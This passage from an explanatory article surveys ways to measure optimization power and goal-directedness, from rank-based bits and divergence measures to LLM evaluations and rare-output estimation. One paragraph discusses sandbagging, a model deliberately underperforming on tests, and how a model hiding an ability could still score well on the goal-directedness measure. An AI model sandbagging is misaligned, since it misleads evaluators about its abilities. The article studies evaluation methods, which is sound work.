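| 50% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 4.18 |
| 100% | 2 | infinite |

The table also shows the loss of linearity. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the world alone or act like the 75 per cent system. It gets the good outcome half the time. The average of the scores for the two behaviours, 0 and 0.79 bits, is 0.40 bits, but the measure gives the coin-tossing system 0.19 bits.

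In the example with three outcomes, the measure ranks the options correctly. Shifting the probabilities from thirds to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 already gives an expected utility of 3, so the sure middle outcome scores only 0.14 bits, while the gamble scores −0.02.

The measure has two practical drawbacks. It applies to distributions, so an evaluator can't use it to score a single run. And when success is nearly certain, the score depends mostly on the failure rate. In the two-outcome case, cutting failures from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds about 2.5 bits, but an evaluator can't tell from a hundred successful runs which rate is the true one.

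Reversing the roles of p and p′ in the divergence avoids the infinite score. Certain success then scores 2 bits, the same as when scoring by rank. The closest distribution also follows Cross and colleagues' exponential formula, in which k sets the strength of optimization. *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels* (2010) describes this result as well known. *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) studies the opposite problem of maximizing expected utility within a fixed limit on the divergence, and proves that k and the divergence rise together.

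k can be converted into bits. If the good and bad outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, raising the good one's probability from 25 to 50 per cent requires a k of 1.10, which converts to 0.21 bits. If the utilities are 10 and 0, k falls to 0.11, but the result is still 0.21 bits.

### Weighting outcomes by their utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a utility-weighted version meant to keep both the bits and the averaging. It calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility, rather than its probability, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It measures utility relative to the worst outcome so that the choice of zero doesn't affect the result.

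With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total utility and scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply all of it, so reaching the middle one scores 0. The even gamble averages 0.40 bits, so it again beats the sure middle outcome. With three outcomes, the second best always scores 0, however close it is to the best. This defeats the purpose of the post, which was to make second place count for more when it is nearly as good as first.

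MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for another reason, which was that adding an outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility would drive the score towards zero. Such an outcome does change the score, but by their formula the score rises. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −100 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.56 bits and the middle one's from 0 to 0.57. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the scores approach the rank-based 1.58 and 0.58, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible by comparison.

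A barely possible, extremely good outcome does drive scores towards zero. Suppose the baseline includes a one-in-a-million chance of a utility of a billion. That outcome supplies nearly all the expected utility, and it counts among the results "at least as good" as any ordinary one, so even the best ordinary outcome scores only about 0.001 bits.

A commenter proposed measuring utility from the default result instead of the worst one. But the baseline's average gain over its own expected utility is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

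### Bits from description length

Data compression offers another way to connect utility with bits. A good code uses short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things, as Morse code does with the letters e and q. Ideally, something with probability P gets a description of −log₂ P bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) imagined a code designed for a world in which desirable things are common. For someone who wants a house, this code describes a finished house briefly and a pile of lumber at length, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

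Any utility function u over finitely many outcomes gives such a code if the imagined probability of outcome x is proportional to 2 raised to the power αu(x), where α is any positive number. The description length is then a constant minus αu(x), so minimizing the average description length is the same as maximizing expected utility. With α = 1 and utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the three descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure middle outcome takes 1.64 bits and the gamble averages 2.64, so the better action has the shorter average description.

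The 1-bit difference is just the difference of 1 in expected utility. If we write the utilities as 0, 30 and 40, the difference becomes 10 bits. Wentworth noted that every utility function has a family of such codes, one for each α. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but concludes that it doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization power.

A reader of Wentworth's post described a world where someone likes three quarters of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Moving to the liked states narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much the person cares. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because compression gives changes a meaningful size that utility lacks. That is true if we count states. But Wentworth's code saves α/4 bits on average if the liked states have utility 1 and the rest 0, and α can be anything.

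Others had found the same free constant earlier. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, assumed that utilities are real numbers, that the utilities of combined events add, up to a constant, and that more likely events have higher utility. They proved that an event's utility must then equal α log P + β, where P is its probability and α can be any positive number. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses such a constant to convert between bits and utility for a decision-maker that is penalized for departing from its default behaviour.

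If a system actually faces such a penalty, we may be able to infer the rate from its behaviour. Suppose it treats the three outcomes equally by default, but produces them 4, 32 and 64 per cent of the time. That fits α = 1 with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Rescaling the utilities to 0, 30 and 40 would change α to 0.1 and leave the product of α and each utility the same. However, α describes how strongly the system responds to differences in utility, not how unlikely its results were.

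### The case for rankings alone

By 2023, Altair had decided that a measure of optimization doesn't need utilities. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, optimization means that a system's state moves up an ordering, which is "emphatically not a utility function". Altair's reason is that utilities are for choosing between uncertain prospects, and many optimizing processes, unlike agents, don't make such choices. In natural selection, mutations arise and some die out, but nothing compares one gamble with another. Altair was also studying systems with no randomness, so there were no uncertain outcomes to average over.

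*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, adds that a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems. But it acknowledges that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up. Comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually also requires a probability distribution or a utility function.

Mateusz Bagiński, who discussed these ideas with Altair, criticized the approach in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024). In his example, one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering alone doesn't determine which is the better optimizer. Converting ranks into bits gives an answer, but Bagiński observed that the best agent is then the one that maximizes a numerical reward, so the measure no longer depends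 only on order.

This is a strong objection to averaging, because average bits are themselves an expected utility, with values set by the baseline. With four equally likely states, the best is worth 2 bits, the second best 1, the third 0.42 and the fourth 0. Bagiński's first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the baseline probabilities are instead 45, 5, 10 and 40 per cent, from best to worst, the first agent averages 0.94 and the second still averages 0.99, so the second now ranks higher even though nobody's preferences have changed.

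Bagiński raised a similar problem about time. If a system passes through many states, an ordering isn't enough to average them. It can only be used to pick out a state, such as the worst, the median or the one at a chosen moment, and each choice favours different behaviour. A system judged by its best moment can lose what it has gained without lowering its score. Altair answered that only the later state matters. That works for a system with a natural finishing point, such as when the coding agent returns its program, but not for one that runs indefinitely.

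### Choosing what to report

Rank-based bits suit an evaluator who wants to know how rare a single result would have been by default. They also work when the goal is pass or fail, because average bits and expected utility then always rank systems in the same order. Expected utility is the chance of passing, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and average bits are that chance multiplied by the bits for a pass.

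If the goal only ranks outcomes and the results vary between runs, the evaluator can report the median score or the full distribution. Reporting 12 bits on half the runs and 4 on the other half is more informative than reporting an average of 8, and it doesn't treat bits as utilities.

Someone choosing which system to use needs the size of the gain. If the user of the coding agent pays for computing time, the useful figure is the average number of seconds saved, with an agreed penalty for programs that fail. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* advised replacing bits in such cases with a measure proportional to utility. The commenter suggested measuring weak optimizers by the gain in baseline standard deviations and strong ones by the fraction of the possible gain achieved, which requires a known upper limit on utility. Both measures fit the formula with s and put different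 tasks on a common scale, though not necessarily a fair one.

The number of standard deviations also reflects rarity. If one base-model program in 4,096 passes a test, a program that passes scores 12 bits. An agent that always passes is about 64 standard deviations above the baseline, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. But if the outcomes include a rare and enormous gain, the standard deviation becomes very large, and ordinary improvements look tiny when measured in standard deviations.

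An evaluator who wants a score in bits that takes utility into account can use Garrabrant's measure if there are enough runs to estimate the failure rate. If there is a suitable set of rival systems, Kosoy's method of counting policies is an alternative, since a policy with lower expected utility can never get the higher score. The size of the gain affects how Kosoy's method ranks policies, but the final score doesn't show it, so an evaluator who cares about it should report it separately.

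## Measuring when the system's goal is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know what a system is aiming at can find high optimization power almost anywhere by choosing a goal to fit the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the example of thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string. There are 2³⁰ possible strings, so whichever one comes up, a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits.

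The mistake is harder to notice when each supposed goal is sensible. Suppose an evaluator finds a program without knowing what the user asked for, and scores it on 4,096 criteria, such as how fast it is, how short it is and how little memory it uses. If the criteria are independent, a program drawn at random from the base model has a 63 per cent chance of scoring at least 12 bits on one or more of them.

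### Charging for the goal

Yudkowsky's remedy counts the bits needed to tell someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is. This information may shorten the description of what happens, but an observer should attribute the goal to the mind only if the whole message, goal included, gets shorter. Naming the random-looking string as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30, so it gains nothing. If all thirty flips land heads, the goal "all heads" also saves 30 bits but might take only 5 to describe, for a net saving of 25. Picking out one of 4,096 criteria takes 12 bits, which cancels the program's score.

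Subtracting the length of a goal's description, in bits, from the score for that goal works for any number of goals, provided that the evaluator fixes the code for describing them before seeing the result and no description is the beginning of another. In such a code, the values of 2^(−length) for all the goals add up to at most 1. For any one goal, a result drawn from the baseline has a net score of at least b bits with probability at most 2^(−b−length). The chance that it does so for at least one goal is therefore at most 2^(−b). A net score of 25 bits or more would arise by luck at most about once in 33 million tries.

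That rules out luck but doesn't establish that the coin has a goal. Like the bottle cap, the coin can be described just as simply without mentioning goals, by saying that it always comes up heads. Attributing a goal to a system is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take, as with the friend driving to the airport. The version of Kosoy's measure for unknown goals makes a similar deduction for complexity.

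Choosing the simplest description of a system can still leave its goal ambiguous. A mouse that always walks away from cheese may dislike cheese and be good at avoiding it, or like cheese and be very bad at finding it. The two descriptions are about equally long. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes the general problem.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

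*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. The paper defines a numerical measure of this predictive usefulness, called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In the main example, a piece of cheese is to a mouse's left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The evaluator begins with a candidate goal, here a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

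The goal alone doesn't predict what the mouse will do, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. The evaluator therefore finds the most random policy that achieves each level of average utility the mouse could reach. "Most random" means highest entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next action. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies follow Cross and colleagues' exponential formula, applied to the expected utility of each action, with β in place of k. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. For a series of decisions, the evaluator calculates the policies backwards from the last decision.

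Next, the evaluator finds the policy in this family that best predicts the mouse, meaning the one that gives the mouse's actual choices the highest average log probability. That policy also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The evaluator then subtracts the average for pure guessing, which is ln 0.5, or −0.69, to get a score of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0.69 nats.

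| Chance of going towards the cheese | Average optimization power, in bits | Maximum entropy goal-directedness, in nats | The same, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |

The new measure is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, whereas average optimization power is not. For a single decision by a system that does better than chance, the new measure equals Garrabrant's measure with the arguments of the divergence swapped and random choice as the baseline.

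The choice of zero and unit for utility doesn't affect the measure, because β adjusts to them. If β were always 1, the perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed towards utilities of 2 and −2 than towards 1 and −1, because its predicted chance of reaching the cheese is 98 per cent with the first pair and only 88 per cent with the second.

The score also has an upper limit, which is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. The limit is 0.69 nats for one choice between two directions and 13.9 nats for ten choices among four directions. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so an evaluator who compares a long task with a short one should also report the limits.

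If nothing a system does can affect the goal, every policy does equally well. The most random of these policies chooses each action with equal probability, so the score is 0. A mouse therefore scores 0 on any goal about tomorrow's weather, even if the weather meets it.

The bottom rows of the table show that multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits a measure of how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident. For anyone who objects, they suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random. An evaluator who uses the unsigned score should at least report whether the system did better or worse than random.

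### Searching for the goal

When there is no candidate goal, the evaluator can search through a set of utility functions and take the highest score. This brings back the problem of the coin if goals may refer to a system's own actions. Every system that acts in a fixed way then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by limiting which variables a goal may refer to, for example to the mouse's position but not its movements, and mention a complexity penalty as an alternative. They also say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because writing that text is the model's own action.

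Leaving out variables has its own risk, since a system may look aimless if the evaluator omits the one it pursues. The variable with the highest score may also be only a step toward the system's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Empowerment, which measures an agent's influence over its future, does not require a goal.

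They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points for being in the top right. The squares between those corners are a cliff, where it loses 10 points. It loses 1 point in any of the remaining squares, and 30 per cent of the time wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each size.

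| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal, in nats | Score when searching for a goal, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true-goal score mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. It rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better than the real goal does. The search therefore finds a narrower goal than the agent actually has.

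If the true goal is among those searched, the search should never give a lower score than that goal does. It gave a lower score for the one-square goal because the search, which used a small neural network to represent utilities, can miss the best answer. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the search's result as a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent made random moves at rates from 10 to 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, it scored 2.4 nats for the true goal and 26.1 nats when the measurement included a search for the goal. At 90 per cent, both scores were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 shows how the known-goal version can mislead. Slips beside a cliff do so much harm that an agent that usually moves correctly can have a poor average result, and therefore a low score for that goal.

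The measure has practical limits too. The evaluator has to run various policies in the system's environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large problems. The score applies only to the situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move may go on to face different situations and get very different scores.

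Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. The mouse scores 0, but 0 is also the highest score any behaviour can get there, so they say that every behaviour is equally directed towards cheese. This objection seems weak, because 0 is the right score when behaviour can't provide any evidence.

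Rajcic and Søgaard's objections about what counts as the goal are stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three. They also imagine two mice racing for the same piece, so that each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Methods for handling this exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of that, since they too treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The score still allows a fair comparison of two systems in the same environment with the same candidate goals.

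### Comparing rival explanations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do not look for the one goal that best fits a policy. They compare two ways in which the policy might have arisen. Someone may have picked it at random from all possible policies, or picked a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is a likelihood ratio:

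G = P(this policy, if drawn for a random reward function) / P(this policy, if drawn at random)

A policy that does well on many reward functions gets a high ratio. The early critic of optimization power asked for this kind of evidence. To penalize complexity, Xu and Rivera also use "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states.

Nobody can list all the reward functions, so they train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on equal numbers of policies of each kind. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, or about 3.2 bits of evidence.

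The results were mixed. In 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states each, policies that came from reward functions stayed put less often and kept more options open. The classifier could use these differences, but it failed to separate sparse from ordinary reward functions. In a game where a taxi collects passengers, a classifier trained on policies for sparse and ordinary rewards did separate them. But it failed seriously as a measure of goal-directedness, because a policy's rating stayed roughly the same when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of its actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

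They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer and others from one random token. A classifier given the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of problems, and it rated copies trained on ten tokens as intermediate. This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace, but not that the one-token models pursue goals.

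Both approaches compare goals only with random behaviour, so a simple reflex can look like a goal. A coin that always lands heads would score the maximum of 1 bit per flip for the goal of landing heads. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) include the reflex as a rival explanation. They start with even odds that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and they allow for occasional errors in both cases. They then update the odds using the system's behaviour.

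One test used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent was something heading for one of the balloons, and a device was something whose next move depended only on its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was better by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. It was still better when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed 36. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was better by about 19 nats. Both explanations fitted a hundred random moves badly, and the probability of a device was 92 per cent. These odds depend on which goals and rules the evaluator allows, and this test allowed very few goals, one for each balloon.

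### Having an ability and using it

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may want it as much as a perfect mouse does but have a worse nose. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't tell the difference. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

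goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average for random actions, and R* is the average the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. The formula has the same form as the one with s in the previous section, but s now differs for each system. A weak model that fully uses its abilities can therefore outscore a strong one that doesn't.

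Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by using tasks that break into parts and testing each part separately. All the tasks involve three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
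| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite slips and distractions | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In the first task, each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, but the model can take any number of measurements. Everitt and colleagues first recorded how far off the model was when it only had to estimate one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the real heights and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. R* is the average height of those towers.

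With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17 cm. Suppose a model's accuracy would let it average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.35 cm. It gains 1.35 cm over random choice out of the 1.8 cm its accuracy allows, so its goal-directedness is 1.35/1.8, or 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task and part of a task, for each number of blocks. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure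 again, but went ahead with a poor pair of towers.

The score differed from plain performance. No model built the towers perfectly in Plan and Execute, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well there as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building on its own but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Their order was similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

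Everitt and colleagues checked whether the longer text of a full task was confusing the models. They led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single long conversation, and performance was generally better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

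*GDM paper*, a reader's post about the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Its main objection is that these scores leave almost no room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the method works only where a task divides cleanly into parts and the results on the parts predict the result on the whole, which excludes much of what people use agents for.

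The post suggests that the measure could help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It could do so only if a model tried hard on the parts of a task and held back on the whole task. A model that held back on both would seem less able than it is and could still score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible for a model that cuts corners but not for one that is hiding an ability. They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model may take few measurements because its training rewarded short answers, in which case it is pursuing another goal rather than failing to pursue any.

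Some of what looks like weak pursuit of a goal may also come from mistaken beliefs about the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied this by having GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, and 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a key did, even though there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.

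Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to reconstruct where the model took the walls, the goal and itself to be. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal on a faulty map, much as Alice pressed her button believing that it made paintings. Some of this agreement could be luck, since more than one of the four possible moves is often right. The reconstructed maps were also blurred, and overall they matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real grids did. Altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's choices, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the reconstructed map.

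## Estimating how rare the target was

Once an evaluator has settled the outcomes, the baseline and the goal, they only need to estimate the probability of hitting the target under the baseline. The simplest way is to draw samples from the baseline and count the hits, meaning the samples at least as good as the system's result.

### How far counting goes

The highest finite score that N samples can give is log₂ N bits, when exactly one sample hits the target. For 10,000 samples, that is 13.3 bits. With no hits, the formula gives an infinite score, but the samples show only that the target is rare. If the probability of a hit were 3 in 10,000, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no hits in 10,000 samples. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the score is at least 11.7 bits, but can't give an upper limit.

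| Hits in 10,000 samples | Estimate, in bits | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11.7 or more |
| 1 | 13.3 | 10.8 to 18.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 to 11.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.4 to 6.9 |

With k hits, the typical error is about 1.44/√k bits. Chance makes the count vary by a fraction of about 1/√k, and a small fractional change in a probability changes its base-2 logarithm by about 1.44 times that fraction. Ten hits give an error of about 0.46 bits, and a hundred give about 0.14.

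The coding agent's score of 12 bits is near the practical limit for sampling. An evaluator who draws 4,096 programs from the base model has a 37 per cent chance of finding none as fast as the agent's, and would need to draw about 410,000 to expect a hundred that are. For a score of 60 bits, the evaluator would need more than 10¹⁸ samples to expect even one.

### Programs that compute and molecules that bind

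Biologists use the same formula and call it functional information, which Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. The outcomes are all the possible configurations of a system, ranked by how well they perform some function. In the basic form, the baseline treats every configuration as equally likely.

*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen and colleagues, 2007) measured rarity in Avida, a simulator of artificial life whose organisms are small computer programs. The researchers generated 10 million random programs of 300 instructions each, drawn from a set of 26 instructions, and counted how many times each program carried out a logical operation called NAND. At roughly this length, about one random program in a thousand could do at least one logical or arithmetic task, which makes that ability worth about 10 bits. Rarity beyond about 23 bits can't be measured with 10 million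 samples, so the experiment covered only the low end of a scale that reaches about 1,410 bits for one particular program of 300 instructions.

The number of bits rose smoothly as the required number of NAND operations went from 2 to 48. It then jumped between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59, and both jumps appeared in every run. Above 73 there were more gaps, but these came from single exceptional programs and could move between runs.

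Hazen and colleagues suggest that the repeatable jumps occur because programs do the task in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum performance. When the requirement exceeds one of these maximums, all the programs that work that way no longer qualify. Subtraction, for example, has a solution five instructions long and a different one of ten. A purely statistical function, such as the number of 1s in a random string of 100 digits, gives a smooth curve. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether jumps are common elsewhere or specific to Avida.

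RNA molecules are harder to count, because a random pool can hold about 10¹⁴ different sequences, too many to test individually. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNA molecules that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells. They measured the information needed to specify each binding structure. A position that must hold one particular base out of four takes 2 bits to specify, and a position where any base will do takes none. The total number of bits gives the rarity of the structure among random sequences.

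Each tenfold gain in binding strength took about 10 more bits, so the better structures were about a thousand times rarer. The bit counts are least certain for the stems, where bases pair up. A pair takes 2 bits if it must be one of the four standard combinations out of sixteen, but only 1.4 if two looser combinations also work. *RNACompress* (2008) notes that Carothers and colleagues needed three complicated methods for the stems. Its own measure of complexity, which is easier to calculate, supported the same trend. The bit counts are also based only on known structures. If unknown structures bind equally well, the target is larger and the true score is lower.

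Jumps make it risky to extend a curve beyond the data. Someone who had seen the Avida curve only up to 48 operations and extended it to 60 would miss two jumps and report too few bits. Extending a curve can also give too many bits, when a rare kind of solution performs much better than the common kind. Suppose that nearly all base-model programs use a slow algorithm, and that each millisecond saved makes them half as common. One program in 100,000 uses a better algorithm and saves 200 milliseconds. Extending the curve for the slow programs gives this program about 200 bits, but its true score is less than 17.

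### Splitting the target into stages

An evaluator can reach a target of one in 4,096 through four easier stages of one in eight. In the coding example, the evaluator draws 100 programs from the base model and finds the running time that the fastest eighth of them beat. The next step is to obtain 100 new programs that follow the baseline but all beat that time, and find what the fastest eighth of those beat. After four rounds, the threshold reaches the agent's running time. The probability is the product of the shares:

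P(target) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × P(stage 4, given stage 3)

Each stage contributes 3 bits, for a total of 12. If all the samples are independent, these 400 programs give an error of about 0.8 bits. Direct counting needs about 15,000 programs to match that error, and with 400 it finds no hits nine times out of ten. The advantage over direct counting grows as the target gets rarer. For a 60-bit target, twenty stages of 1,000 samples each give an error of about half a bit, again assuming independent samples.

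The hard part is obtaining samples that follow the baseline but have already passed a stage. A common method copies the samples that passed and makes small random changes to them. It rejects any change that makes a copy fail, and accepts the others with probabilities that keep the samples in their baseline proportions. However, the copies resemble their originals, so calculating the error as if the samples were independent underestimates it.

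Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated in stages how often random prompts make a language model produce at least 20,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts led to answers longer than 878 tokens. A tenth of those passed 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those passed 8,118. About a third of the prompts that passed 8,118 tokens reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 3.35 in 10,000, or 11.5 bits. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct samples would have produced about one answer of that length.

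To check the method, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four easier cases. In every case, the average estimate fell within the 95 per cent range from direct counting. They claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range they could check this way. The estimates also depended on the baseline. They drew their random prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about a hundred, or 6.6 bits.

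One of their results shows how badly extrapolation can fail. With Nemotron Nano 9B, a model from Nvidia, one prompt in ten led to more than 637 tokens and one in a hundred to more than 1,267. Doubling the length added about 3.3 bits, and at that rate an answer of 20,000 tokens would come to about 20 bits. The staged estimate was only 6.7 bits, because 93 per cent of the prompts that passed 1,267 tokens went on to reach 20,000.

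Because a language model writes one token at a time, an evaluator can also apply the stages within an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed number of partly written answers, each weighted by its share of the probability. At set points, they group answers that seem to be heading the same way and give each group about the same number of continuations, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total final weight of the answers that hit the target. Averaged over many runs, it is correct for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes single runs unreliable.

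One test of the new method used a small model that writes children's stories, and the target was a toxic continuation of a given opening. About a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, or 16.3 bits. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. With the best grouping, which relied at first on the model's internal activity, the average estimate was within 1 per cent of the direct count. With random groups, the average estimate was 73 per cent too high, and 91 per cent of the runs returned zero.

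The 1 per cent figure is partly luck, because the direct count rests on about 13 hits and could easily be wrong by a quarter. Even with the best grouping, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, and the method needed about half as many samples as direct counting for the same precision. That reduction is useful but far smaller than in the ideal calculation for stages.

### Sampling from a different distribution

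In importance sampling, the evaluator draws from a substitute distribution that hits the target often, then corrects for the substitution. The correction uses the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a particular output is under one policy than under another. If p is the baseline and q the substitute, then

P(target) = the average, over samples x from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x is a hit and 0 if it is not

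Suppose a model tuned for speed matches the agent's program half the time, while the base model does so once in 4,096 tries. On average, the tuned model's hits are 1/2,048 as likely under the base model, and multiplying this by one half gives the base model's rate of 1/4,096. If the ratios are all similar, a few dozen samples from the tuned model are enough. The evaluator must calculate each output's probability under both models, which usually requires access to more than the models' answers.

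The standard test of such methods on language models comes from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities from 2³² samples (about 4 billion) and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, or about 17 to 30 bits. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so direct counting would usually find no cases.

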